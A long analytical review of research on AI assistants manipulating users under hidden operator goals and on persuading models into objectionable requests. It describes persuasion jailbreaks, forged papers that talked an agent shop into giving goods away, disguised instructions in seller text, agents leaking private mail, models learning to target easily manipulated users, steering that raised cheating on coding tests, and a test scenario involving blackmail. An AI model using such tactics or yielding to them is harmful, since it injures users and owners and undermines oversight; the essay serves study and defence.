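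Together, these experiments suggest that the hidden goal accounts for most of the effect on people's decisions. An adviser that argues competently for one option and doesn't say why can change many decisions without any special psychological technique. So mentioning Maureen's sleepless night may gain an assistant little beyond what a fluent, one-sided recommendation would have achieved.

That conclusion holds for the people in the experiments, who were not representative of those at risk. Sabour and colleagues excluded anyone whose health might have made the study distressing. Shen and colleagues avoided high-stakes questions. Greubel and colleagues had people choose between imaginary funds, not decide whether they could pay for a parent's care. Someone who cannot think clearly might be much easier to influence. Researchers could test this without endangering anyone by having an assistant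 steer mildly worried people towards options that are good for them, and randomly varying whether it mentions their worry.

### Who can set a hidden goal

An operator needs no technical skill to set such a goal, because it writes the system prompt, and it may not intend to exploit anyone. When Jiang and colleagues stated only the goal, without mentioning anxiety, poverty or any other weakness, the models still found weaknesses to exploit. A sales manager who writes one sentence about promoting the voucher could therefore create an assistant that presses hardest on customers who are short of money, and never learn of it unless someone reads the conversations. There are many such operators. Jiang and colleagues cite a count of more than 10,000 websites that run chatbot plug-ins made by other companies. An assistant's own developer has a similar motive if it sells advertisements inside chats.

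A malicious app maker has the same control and less to lose. He may also want the disclosures themselves, as with the itinerary chatbot that asks a traveller for financial details. At the 2025 USENIX Security conference, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues presented *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, a randomised trial with 502 people. They instructed chatbots to draw out personal details using various strategies, and these chatbots obtained significantly more than ordinary ones did. The most effective strategy was a social one, in which the chatbot behaved like a sympathetic companion, and it did not make users feel much more at risk. Such a chatbot could ask Maureen about her mother, her savings and how she is sleeping, and use the answers in its next message.

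An outsider has a harder task, because he would have to plant his instructions somewhere the assistant reads, such as a web page or its memory, and hope that it obeys text that has no authority over it. He would not normally see the conversation, so he could not study Maureen himself. But if the assistant adopted the planted goal, it would already know about her worries and could tailor its approach to them. Jiang and colleagues put every goal in the system prompt in their tests, so their figures do not measure how often this would work.

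An assistant can also learn to manipulate users without anyone giving it that goal. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (late 2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models to win approval from simulated users, some of whom were easy to win over by manipulation, such as telling them what they wanted to hear. According to Jiang and colleagues, the models learned to target the users most open to manipulation. They did so even when such users were only 2 per cent of the total, and they still treated everyone else properly. An inspector who sampled a few dozen conversations would probably have found nothing wrong.

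The models in that study were small by current standards and the users were programs, so it provides little evidence of how often today's assistants do this. It is still useful because it shows how the behavior can arise. Training rewards responses that users approve of. If some users approve of flattery and others approve of good advice, a model that can tell them apart will score best by flattering the first group and giving good advice to the second.

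### Detecting it from the conversation

A regulator or consumer group usually sees only what the customer sees. To test whether that is enough, Jiang and colleagues trained small classifiers on replies from the open-source models.

The best classifier correctly sorted 79 per cent of a set of pushes, half exploitative and half ordinary sales talk, from the reply alone, and 83 per cent when it was also given the customer's message. General-purpose models not trained for the task sorted at most 62 per cent correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The trained classifiers worked about as well on replies from GPT and Gemini, which were not in their training data. So a platform could train a detector on replies from free models and use it to check assistants built on commercial ones.

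In practice, most replies are innocent, which makes the task harder. In one realistic test, 9.1 per cent of replies were exploitative pushes. At the rates that the researchers report for one of their better classifiers, checking 1,000 such replies would go roughly like this:

- 91 replies would be exploitative;
- the classifier would catch 61 of them and miss 30;
- it would also flag about 32 innocent replies;
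- about one in three of its alarms would therefore be false.

That is good enough to choose conversations for a person to read, but not to penalise a company automatically. The classifiers missed more exploitation of vulnerable customers than of the comfortable customers in the control messages. One classifier missed more than a quarter of the exploitative pushes aimed at people short of money. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a kind sentence about someone's money troubles and a manipulative one share most of their words. Classifiers also did worse on a weakness absent from their training, which is a concern because people have many more weaknesses than the four in the study.

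Detecting exploitation does not show who is responsible for it. Models sometimes push an option unprompted, as the open-source ones did in 13.9 per cent of replies when the operator had set no goal, so an operator could plausibly blame the model. The researchers tested whether a classifier could distinguish pushes caused by an operator's goal from unprompted ones. Its score was the probability that it would rank a randomly chosen operator-driven push above a randomly chosen unprompted one, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

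| How the operator gave the goal | Open-source models | Commercial models |
|---|---|---|
| Simply stated | 94.9% | 93.7% |
| With points for success | 98.4% | 94.8% |
| With an order to hide it | 61.2% | 53.3% |

Adding one instruction to conceal the goal made the classifier nearly useless for this purpose. Two annotators who judged 50 pushes from the hidden-goal condition did little better, getting 56 and 66 per cent right. Exploitation remained as detectable as before, so an auditor could show that a reply had used a customer's distress but not that anyone had asked for it.

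Training on a mixture of instructions, including orders to hide the goal, raised the score on commercial models from 53.3 to 84.3 per cent. The improvement depends on anticipating how operators will hide their goals. The score was about 80 per cent when the researchers trained on other ways of concealing a goal but left out the style they were testing, and it stayed near 60 when they trained only on goals nobody had tried to hide.

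Shen and colleagues ran several existing methods for detecting manipulation on their own conversations and compared the results with how much people's beliefs had changed. Only a general rating of persuasiveness correlated with the change, and only weakly. The methods may be good at finding manipulative language, which is their purpose, but an auditor could not use them to estimate harm.

Jiang and colleagues suggest a simpler way to find out whether an operator has set a goal. Platforms could require operators to register their commercial goals, and an auditor could then look them up. An honest business would lose little. A fraudster would leave the entry blank, but an assistant that repeatedly pushed users without a registered goal would itself be a reason to investigate.

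### The European ban

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits some of this conduct. It bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation, and separately bans those that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and a company that breaks either can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

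Both also apply only if the system aims to materially distort someone's behaviour or has that effect. As Akbulut and colleagues point out, the practice must also cause, or be likely to cause, significant harm. An assistant that talked a customer out of finishing antibiotics might well meet the harm condition. One that cost an airline passenger $270 by selling the voucher probably would not, even if it did the same to thousands of others, although a court could decide differently if the passenger needed that money for rent.

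Serious financial hardship could count as an economic situation under the Act's list of vulnerabilities, and the preamble gives extreme poverty as an example. But one sleepless night is not obviously a matter of age, disability or social position, so Maureen might have to rely on the ban on manipulative techniques, which applies only if the technique appreciably impaired her ability to make an informed decision.

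A regulator would not have to prove that the operator intended to exploit anyone, because an effect is enough. This partly makes up for the difficulty of tracing a concealed goal. The regulator would still need evidence of what happened to the customer after the conversation, and a transcript normally ends before she signs the loan.

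## Persuading the model itself

Most of the attacks described so far targeted a person. An attacker can also try to persuade the assistant to release Maureen's files or answer a request it should refuse. A profile of the model could help with this only if models respond to persuasion. There is now good evidence that the wording of a request changes what models do, but it is less clear that social influence is the reason.

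### Seven principles of influence

The psychologist Robert Cialdini has grouped the ways people persuade each other into seven principles, such as deferring to experts and returning favours. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) tested all seven on Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, a *PNAS* paper that Cialdini co-wrote. All three are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and come from their makers' smaller, cheaper lines.

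The researchers asked each model for help with six things it should refuse. They had tested a longer list and kept only requests that models sometimes answered and sometimes refused, so that a change of wording could affect the result. For each principle, they wrote a persuasive message and a control meant to match it in length, tone and context but leave the principle out. In the test of authority, for instance, the request came from a famous scientist in one version and a stranger in the other. Three models, six requests, seven principles and two versions make 252 combinations. The researchers ran each one 500 times, for a total of 126,000 conversations.

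Models complied with requests they should have refused in 35.3 per cent of conversations with the control messages and 51.3 per cent with the persuasive ones.

| Principle | What the persuasive message relied on | Control | Persuasive message | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | The model had already answered a milder request | 47% | 83% | 36 |
| Unity | A family tie to the person asking | 23% | 45% | 22 |
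| Social proof | Other people commonly do the same | 57% | 76% | 19 |
| Authority | A famous expert was asking | 25% | 35% | 10 |
| Scarcity | Time was about to run out | 54% | 63% | 9 |
| Liking | Praise | 19% | 26% | 7 |
| Reciprocity | The user had taken trouble over a favour | 24% | 31% | 7 |

The persuasive version increased compliance in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and the increase was statistically significant in 19. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, says persuasion more than doubled the odds of compliance overall. The raw compliance rates show a slightly smaller increase, of about 1.9 times.

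Another model graded each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or a full one, and its grades correlated fairly well (0.73) with those of two human raters. According to PsyPost's *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*, the 35.3 per cent covers models that complied "in some capacity", so it seems to include partial answers, which left out necessary details. Some of the extra compliance may therefore have been of little use to an attacker. The researchers deliberately chose borderline requests, so these rates do not show how often models comply in everyday use, and a message that works on such requests may not work on those that models always refuse.

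### Why the principles cannot be ranked

Meincke and colleagues warn against concluding from the table that commitment is the strongest principle and that liking and reciprocity are the weakest. The control for social proof, which was supposed to contain no persuasion, got more compliance than the persuasive messages for authority, unity, liking and reciprocity did. Compliance varied by up to 38 points among the controls, more than twice the average effect of adding a principle. So the rest of the message mattered at least as much as the principle did.

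The rises are also hard to compare because the starting rates differ. A rate of 57 per cent can rise by at most 43 points, while a rate of 19 per cent can rise by 81. The rate rose more for scarcity (nine points) than for liking (seven), but the odds rose more for liking, by a factor of 1.50 compared with 1.45 for scarcity.

Another problem is that the study tested each principle with only one pair of messages, adapted to each request. Running a message 500 times gives a precise compliance rate for that message but little evidence of how another appeal to the same principle would perform. The researchers' pilot suggests that the results could be very different. *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) reports 28,000 conversations with an older model, GPT-4o mini, in which persuasion raised compliance from 33.3 to 72.0 per cent. When the request was to insult the user, a scarcity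 appeal that set a time limit raised compliance from 13 to 85 per cent. This was one of the largest effects in the pilot, whereas scarcity ranked near the bottom in the later study.

The overall effect fell from about 39 points in the pilot to 16 in the main study. Newer models may be harder to persuade, but the requests and most of the messages had changed too, so the two figures do not measure progress.

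### What an attacker can do without a profile

All three models got the same messages. The researchers had studied the models' answers beforehand, which is a little like profiling, but they used what they learned to choose the requests, not to tailor the wording to a particular model, so an attacker could have done as well with a stock argument.

Untailored attempts at requests like these already succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time, so a message tailored to one model would have to beat that rate, not 35.3 per cent, to show a benefit from profiling.

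Liking comes closest of the seven principles to playing on a target's feelings, and praise raised compliance by only seven points. This result comes from one wording, so it does not prove that flattery is weak in general, but it gives an attacker little reason to look for a model's equivalent of Maureen's sleepless night.

The models sometimes named the tactic in their reasoning, and one wrote that the user was "trying to butter me up". People, too, often become harder to persuade once they notice a tactic, and Meincke and colleagues expect persuaders to respond with subtler appeals. They also argue that the weakness must lie deeper than explicit reasoning, because reasoning did not remove it. They may be right, but every model in the main study had reasoning switched on, so the experiment cannot show how much worse the models would have done without it.

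### Why wording moves models

Meincke and colleagues say they do not know exactly why persuasion works on models. The explanation they find most plausible begins with the text that models learn from, in which people defer to experts, return favours, stick to what they have agreed and treat their own group more leniently than strangers. A model that learns to continue such text also learns these patterns. Developers then train the model on human ratings, and raters tend to prefer polite and cooperative answers. This would reward the model for giving way to social pressure, as a polite person might.

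Alternatively, the persuasive messages may have worked by changing the information the model had, rather than through social pressure. A model has to judge from the text who is making a risky request and why. A pharmacist might answer a colleague's question about a dangerous dose but refuse a stranger's, and nobody would say that the colleague had manipulated the pharmacist.

Unity is the clearest case of an effect with several possible explanations. In one test on Claude Haiku 4.5, reported by Knowledge at Wharton, compliance rose from 6 to 66 per cent when the request came from a relative instead of a stranger. The model may have treated the relative more leniently, as the principle predicts, or it may equally have rated a relative as less likely to mean harm. Part of the gap could also arise because a stranger who walks up and asks for something dangerous is suspicious. Social proof is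 ambiguous in the same way, because saying that many people do something also makes it sound routine.

Precedent could also explain the commitment result. By the time the model received the real request, the conversation already contained a full answer to a similar one, and models tend to continue in the manner of the preceding text. The control was the request with no earlier exchange. A fairer control would have had the model answer an unrelated question first. Without one, the 36-point rise could come from something like a wish to be consistent, from the example in the conversation, or from both.

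Praise and the favour, the two messages that gave the least information about whether the request was legitimate, had the smallest effects. This fits the rival explanation but supports it only weakly, because the ranking is so unreliable.

A better test would use requests that no model has any reason to refuse, so that the trustworthiness of the person asking doesn't matter. Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Measuring Pragmatic Influence in LLM Instructions*, using five models that anyone can download. They gave each model two harmless instructions that contradicted each other, such as to argue that remote work helps productivity and to argue that it harms it. Given only these instructions, the models tried to follow both in between 75 and 97 per cent of cases. The researchers then put a short phrase, averaging eight words, before the second instruction and recorded which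 instruction the model followed. They used 400 phrases, covering 13 strategies, and 50 pairs of instructions, with each pair in both orders.

Any extra text might draw attention to the second instruction, so the researchers also tested meaningless filler in the same place. The filler did change the results, but the share of replies that followed only the second instruction was 43 to 233 per cent higher with the meaningful phrases than with filler, depending on the model. The ten most effective phrases got the model to follow the second instruction in 74 to 85 per cent of cases, and the ten least effective in under 11 per cent.

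So a few words of social framing can influence a model even when they don't mention danger or permission. This counts against the simplest version of the rival explanation. But the phrases may still have indicated which instruction the user cared about more. Someone given two contradictory orders, one marked urgent, would sensibly follow the urgent one. Blunt commands to put the second instruction first were among the strongest strategies, along with claims of high status and reminders of past favours, and a blunt command can work without any social relationship. Even the reminders were not purely social, since one of the published examples also asks for help "now", which marks the second instruction as the current one.

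The two studies found nearly opposite results for reciprocity and social proof. Reciprocity was among the strongest strategies in Geng and colleagues' study and social proof among the weakest, whereas Meincke and colleagues found that reciprocity was among the weakest and social proof had the third-largest rise. If models had simply absorbed a human tendency to follow the crowd, it should have shown up in both studies. The information account better explains the social proof results, because hearing that others do the same is relevant to whether a risky request is normal but does not help a model choose between two harmless instructions. However, the studies used different models, messages and measures, so this comparison is only suggestive.

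Geng and colleagues don't settle on a mechanism, and both explanations are probably partly right. Researchers could separate them further by giving a model the same fact once as a plain entry in a file and once as a personal appeal. If the plain entry were equally persuasive, the effect would come from the fact rather than the appeal.

The answer matters more for defence than for attack. If models comply because they accept false claims about the situation, developers can have the models check those claims or give them less weight. If models comply because of the tone itself, checking facts will not be enough. An attacker who invents a relative or an expert is using social engineering in either case, because the claim is a lie.

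### Shops run by an agent

An agent is an assistant that can act as well as write, for example by sending email or spending money. Talking an agent into a bad decision can therefore harm its owner even if nobody uses what it writes.

In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, who were Anthropic staff, through the office chat. *Project Vend* reports that staff talked Claude into providing numerous discount codes and giving away some items, from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. After an employee pointed out that almost all its customers qualified for its staff discount, Claude announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it brought them back within days.

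Persuasion was only one reason the shop failed to make money. The agent also sold metal cubes at a loss because it quoted prices without looking up what they cost. It did refuse when staff tried to order sensitive items and get instructions for making harmful substances. A model can evidently resist dangerous requests but still give in on prices, perhaps because its training covers dangerous requests in detail and includes little about discounts. Anthropic guesses that training Claude to be helpful made it too willing to grant whatever customers asked.

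A December follow-up, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), used newer Claude models, gave the shopkeeper better tools and added a second agent as its chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent and giveaways by half. But the chief executive tripled the number of refunds, doubled the number of store credits, and approved about eight requests for leniency for every one it turned down. It ran on the same model as the shopkeeper, so it had many of the same weaknesses. A procedural rule to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price helped more.

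The staff also found new tricks. During a vote on a name for the chief executive, one of them claimed that a whole part of the company had backed one choice. The shopkeeper accepted this without evidence, then announced that a member of staff had been elected to run the business. The people overseeing the experiment had to take back control.

These customers worked for the company that built the model and had months to learn which tactics worked on the shop, so they were better placed than most outsiders to profile it. But asking for a discount takes no special knowledge, and neither report describes anyone profiling the shop methodically.

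Outsiders were at least as successful at persuading the agent. Anthropic also lent the shop to the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom, where nearly 70 journalists had access to it. In an account that To Vima republished, the reporter Joanna Stern says one colleague took more than 140 messages to persuade the agent that it was a Soviet vending machine, and it then declared a day of free goods. Another cited an invented company rule and told it to stop charging, and it set every price to zero. By about that time, the agent had lost more than $1,000 and had bought a live fish and a PlayStation 5, which the newsroom returned.

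The second version, with a newer model and the chief executive, resisted for a while. Then a reporter produced forged board papers suspending the chief executive's powers and all for-profit sales. The two agents discussed it and made everything free again.

The forger did use some knowledge of the target. The forged papers named people in the newsroom's chat as board members and were aimed at the one agent that was blocking the giveaways. But the forger was drawing on how the business was organised, not on how the model reacted to different arguments, and anyone in the chat could have picked that up. The same kind of knowledge helps someone build a good pretext for deceiving a person.

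Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the agent may have lost track of its instructions because the conversation had filled its context window, the limited amount of text a model can process at once. If so, the 140 messages may have succeeded partly because of their combined length. Anthropic also said this version had fewer safeguards than the models it provides to customers.

### Agents that buy from strangers

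An agent that shops for someone reads text written by sellers it has no information about. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which agents ordered meals and hired contractors for invented customers. In some trials, one business filled its description with false awards, invented reviews or frightening claims about competitors. In others, the description contained text disguised as instructions from the system.

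The customers lost simulated money to the dishonest business. False awards and reviews won extra payments from some of the weaker models, and the disguised instructions often captured all of their payments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. Every agent read the same description, so the business used no knowledge of the particular agent it was dealing with.

An agent that orders from a restaurant because of a fake award may have reasoned sensibly from false information, as a human diner might, rather than given in to pressure. The remedy would be a way to verify awards, since a model that was only better at resisting pressure would still be fooled.

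The same experiments also showed a weakness unrelated to persuasion. The agents accepted the first offer they received in 60 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the market, and hardly ever accepted the third. A seller who knew this could gain more by replying quickly than by claiming a fake award.

### Agents that handle mail

Maureen's assistant would be a more tempting target if it could read her email. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave several agents email accounts, long-term memory and control of their own computers, then invited 20 researchers to try to break them over two weeks. The agents ran on Claude Opus or Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model. The researchers were looking for failures and did not record every unsuccessful attempt, so the results show which failures can happen but not how often.

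Two of the attacks exposed private mail. In one, a researcher accused an agent of breaching privacy, said that time was short and asked for a list of recent messages. The agent handed over 124 records, mostly of emails that had nothing to do with the researcher, and later the full text of nine. In the other, the researcher mentioned the owner by name and claimed to need help with an urgent project. The agent refused a direct request for the owner's social security number but passed on an email that contained it, along with bank and medical details. (The owner was fictional, and the team had planted the details.)

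Neither attack depended on knowing how the particular model responded to argument. The first used blame and urgency, which might also work on a busy clerk. The second used a fact about the owner, which makes it closer to route 3 than to route 4. The second may not strictly have been persuasion either, since the agent had no rule against forwarding ordinary mail and seems not to have connected the harmless-looking request with the number it had just protected.

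Other attempts failed. One researcher praised an agent's technical skill and challenged it to send an email under a false sender's name. It refused, even after the researcher called the task a harmless exercise. Another researcher wrote to two agents, claiming to be their real owner and to have lost control of the owner's accounts to an impostor. Both agents recognised this as social engineering. But they confirmed their view by sending a question to the account that had supposedly been stolen, and a real thief would have given the same reassuring answer.

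Impersonation succeeded elsewhere through persistence, without a profile. Several researchers tried to pose as an agent's owner and failed before one succeeded by starting a new private conversation, where the agent had no record of its earlier suspicions. The agent then deleted files that held its memory and settings.

Only one of these attacks drew heavily on the agent's own history. The agent had published a post that named six researchers without their consent, and one of them complained. The agent apologised and offered to remove the name. The researcher rejected each remedy, and the agent kept offering more. It deleted the researchers' details from its stored memory, agreed to leave the chat server and stopped helping people who had no part in the dispute. It refused to erase its memory completely, even in exchange for forgiveness. The episode ended when the owner told the agent to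 stay on the server.

Shapira and colleagues think the pressure worked because the agent had done something wrong. The complaint justified removing a name, and it became manipulation only when the researcher used it to extract concessions that no longer had much to do with the harm. To do this, the researcher needed to know one true thing about the agent, which the agent had posted in public.

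## Whether a profile helps to persuade a model

Route 4 depends on an attacker being able to learn how to persuade a model by studying its answers. For this to be worth his time, the answers must reveal something that is specific to that model, remains true when he returns, and leads him to an approach that works better than a stock argument. Route 3 depends instead on the assistant's assumptions about its user.

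### Which model it is

Models have recognisable verbal habits. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, collected 11,000 replies from each of five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and trained a classifier on most of the replies. It correctly named the source of 97.1 per cent of unseen replies, against 20 per cent for guessing. Chen, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Token Prediction as Implicit Classification to Identify LLM-Generated Text*, also found distinct styles in models such as GPT-3.5 and PaLM. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) calls identifying the source model "relatively straightforward".

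These habits are hard to disguise. Shuffling the words of each reply barely lowered the accuracy of Sun and colleagues' classifier, so a model's choice of words carries much of the signal. Accuracy stayed above 90 per cent after another model had reworded or translated the replies. The classifier was much less accurate at finer distinctions. It identified which of four sizes of Qwen2.5 had written a reply only 59.8 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. It could hardly detect the settings that control how randomly a model picks its words. It also chooses only among models it has trained on, so it would misidentify a newly released model.

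An attacker seldom needs any of this, because most products state which model they use and developers publish how their models should behave. *SpecEval* (2025) tests models against such documents. OpenAI's rules at the time were that models should refuse in about one sentence, without preaching. When the researchers asked for help with a phishing message, GPT-4.1 declined in one short sentence, as anyone who had read the rules could have predicted. Claude 3.7 and an early Gemini 2 model also criticized the request when they declined.

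Style is more useful when an operator hides the model behind its own brand. An attacker could use it to work out which model answers customers at Maureen's bank, then look up what others have published about that model.

### What its lasting tendencies are

Researchers have profiled models with the questionnaires that psychologists use on people, but a model's answers may depend on the character it has been told to play. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) gave eight models an 18-item questionnaire under four assigned identities, with statements such as that the world is pretty safe. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered every item under three of the identities, but in all 173 recorded attempts it refused to answer as the fourth, a tax accountant who helps clients evade taxes. The other seven models accepted that role. In real products, the operator's system prompt often assigns a character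 too, so scores from a model tested without one may not describe the assistant that Maureen uses.

An attacker probably learns more from the refusal than from the scores, because the refusal is an example of the behaviour he wants to predict. A model that describes itself as agreeable may only be producing the answers an agreeable person would give. None of the studies discussed here tests whether such a model also grants more requests that it should refuse, or whether its scores remain stable after an update.

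Counting refusals is more direct. *PowerBench* (2026) gave 24 models requests for help with shifting power between people or groups, and a set of control requests. The models' average refusal rates ranged from 1.3 to 35.2 per cent. Their order was similar for any two types of request, with rank correlations between 0.61 and 0.88 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). Strictness is therefore a fairly general feature of a model, and an attacker can observe it from outside.

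But a refusal rate only helps him predict how much resistance he will meet, not how to overcome it. A fraudster who can use any model can pick a lenient one, whereas a thief who wants Maureen's files has to deal with the assistant she chose. The thief also gains nothing by profiling a model for tendencies that all models share. For example, all 24 models refused requests to take power from somebody else more often than they refused other power-shifting requests.

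### What state it is in

A human target's mood can affect how well a message works, at least in principle. In April 2026, Anthropic researchers reported that a model has something that works a little like mood. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied Claude Sonnet 4.5 as follows:

1. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, with a character who felt that emotion.
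2. They recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, and averaged them for each emotion.
3. They subtracted the average across all emotions, which left a pattern, or vector, characteristic of each one.
4. They added a vector to the model's activations, or subtracted it, while the model worked on a task. This is called steering.

Some of the tasks were programming problems that no honest solution could pass. The model cheated about 5 per cent of the time when the researchers steered it strongly against "desperate", and about 70 per cent of the time when they steered it strongly towards "desperate". Cheating fell from about 65 per cent to 10 per cent as they steered more strongly towards "calm".

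A model's internal state can greatly change its behaviour, but its outputs don't reliably show that state. Steering towards "desperate" made the model cheat more without leaving any clear sign of emotion in what it wrote. Steering against "calm" did leave signs, such as outbursts in capital letters. An attacker who watched for emotional language would therefore miss the desperate state.

The patterns also reflect the passage the model is processing more than any lasting mood. Sofroniew and colleagues found no persistent activity that represented the assistant's own emotional state, although the model can use earlier parts of a conversation. An attacker therefore has no reason to wait for a vulnerable mood, and has to create any state he wants through what he writes.

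Some evidence suggests that text can shift a model's internal patterns. In a test where an earlier version of the model could blackmail an executive, the scenarios that led to more blackmail also produced more "desperate" activity before the model began its reply. But this is a correlation across only six scenarios, and the large effects came from changing the activations directly, which users can't do through chat. No one has tested whether an ordinary message can shift the patterns enough to make an assistant release private files.

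Someone who downloads an open model can examine its internal workings. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) describes similar patterns in nine small open models and reports that steering changed behaviour at every size tested. If Maureen's assistant ran on one of these models, an attacker could study a copy. But he could also try messages on the copy and keep the ones that worked, without measuring anything inside it.

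Critics dispute whether these patterns should be called emotions. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues that they alter Claude's output without reorganising attention, decision speed and motivation the way emotions do in living things. According to *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), a model trained on human writing could acquire the concept of fear, and write accordingly, without any fear of its own. An attacker needs to predict what a model will do, whether or not it feels anything. If the patterns describe the scene in the text rather than the assistant, experience of exploiting frightened people may not carry over to models. Sofroniew and colleagues' own results give some support to that reading, since the same patterns appear for users and fictional characters.

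### Whether knowing the model raises success

The same appeal can have opposite effects on different models. Invoking a famous expert made the three models in Meincke and colleagues' study more compliant. *Food Noise & False Safety* (2026) tested three other models on questions about eating disorders. A false claim of professional authority made Qwen considerably more compliant, while Gemma still mostly refused. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026), unverifiable claims of authority made four small open models refuse more often, though the effect was much weaker in German than in French.

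An attacker who knows which model he faces could therefore avoid an appeal that is likely to backfire. However, once he had the model's name, he could learn which appeals to avoid from published tests, so profiling would help only if he learned something more from it.

Liu and Lin (2025), in *Breaking Minds, Breaking Systems*, found that success was highest when the approach matched a persona they had assigned to GPT-4. Matching a persona they had chosen is easier than finding a weakness in an unfamiliar model. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PsychJail*, found that four models differed in which kinds of persuasion worked on them, but call their psychological reading of those differences a conjecture.

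Profiling can work only if models differ in this way, but even then it may not beat trial and error. Suppose an attacker could start afresh after each refusal, and each attempt independently had a 51.3 per cent chance of success, the rate for Meincke and colleagues' untailored messages. The probability that at least one of three attempts succeeded would be 1 − 0.487³, or about 88 per cent. The true figure would be lower because models refuse some requests nearly every time. Even so, a profile has limited room to improve the success rate for borderline requests, and nobody has shown that it helps with those that models almost always refuse.

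In a fair test, researchers would question several models on harmless subjects and use the answers to choose an approach for each. They would then try three approaches on each model, using the same number of messages: the one chosen for that model, one chosen for a different model, and the best stock argument. If the approach chosen for Gemini worked as well on Claude as the one chosen for Claude, the profile would not have helped.

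### Memory and agreement

Researchers have already used a mismatched profile as a control in experiments on what assistants know about their users. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user when the situation calls for correction or resistance. Working at Meta, they wrote 3,298 messages, each meant to draw such agreement from an assistant on behalf of one invented person. They sent these messages to 14 models, preceded by different kinds of context.

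| What came before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| That person's profile | +6.97 |
| That person's profile, then a long conversation with them | +3.53 |
| That person's profile, then a long technical conversation | +2.42 |
| A long personal conversation, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Someone else's profile | Little change |
| A long technical conversation, no profile | −1.45 |

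A profile made the models more agreeable when it fitted the message, but not in general. The effect was smaller when a long conversation separated the profile from the message. It also varied widely between models, from a rise of 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) found larger effects with real users. Thirty-eight American students used a chatbot for two weeks, making 90 queries each on average. The researchers then asked five models about ten personal conflicts in which a Reddit forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong. In 30 per cent of its replies without any context, Gemini 2.5 Pro did not suggest that the writer was at all at fault. Adding a memory profile distilled from a student's conversations raised that share by an estimated 45 percentage points. The rise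 was 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini, while GPT-5.1 showed no significant change.

For the three models that became more agreeable, the full conversations had effects of between 2 and 12 points, much smaller than those of the short profiles. The profiles came with an instruction to personalise, which may explain part of the difference. But *Recalling Too Well* (2026) reports a similar pattern across three memory systems and five models: extracted memories increased sycophancy more than plain chat history did. A plausible reason is that extracted memories keep a user's mistaken belief but omit the assistant's correction. One of the paper's proposed remedies is to keep the assistant's side of the conversation as well as the user's.

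### Memory and refusals

A model that agrees too readily with a user about a quarrel may still refuse a dangerous request. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested dangerous requests directly in *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*. They gave five models harmful requests, first with no memory and then with three true, harmless notes from an invented user's past conversations.

| Model | Compliance without memory | Compliance with memory, across five memory systems |
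|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5% to 29.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 23.1% | 26.8% to 29.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8% | 19.9% to 24.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 14.0% to 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4% to 30.9% |

Guo and colleagues think that a note can suggest an innocent reason for a request. A model that would refuse a stranger's question about starting fires might answer the same question from a keen hiker. To test this, they added conversations on a single theme, such as money troubles or loneliness. Compliance rose mainly for requests on related subjects and stayed level or fell for others. This suggests that adding text was not enough by itself to weaken the refusals.

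They also rewrote the harmful requests to suit each user's life. The rewritten requests worked about as well as the ordinary ones when the model had no memory of the user, but much better when the user's memory was loaded. The increase was largest for a user who had lost people close to her and relied on the assistant emotionally, and smallest for one who talked mostly about daily routine.

*Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) seems to contradict this. Yildirim put a few lines about a user's ordinary job and hobbies before each of 176 agent tasks. DeepSeek 3.2's average score for completing harmful tasks fell from 38.9 to 32.1 per cent, and to 29.2 per cent when the user also mentioned a mental health condition. Other models' scores mostly fell too, though the effects were modest and not always statistically significant. Agents also did worse on harmless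 tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 27.8 per cent of them without the description and 46.0 per cent with both the description and the mental health disclosure.

The two results are consistent if a description helps only when it is relevant to the task. Yildirim's description had nothing to do with the tasks, so it gave the models no innocent explanation for them. The studies also used different models and kinds of task, so this explanation isn't certain. If it is right, a thief posing as Maureen would gain nothing by mentioning her sleepless nights, and might make the assistant more cautious.

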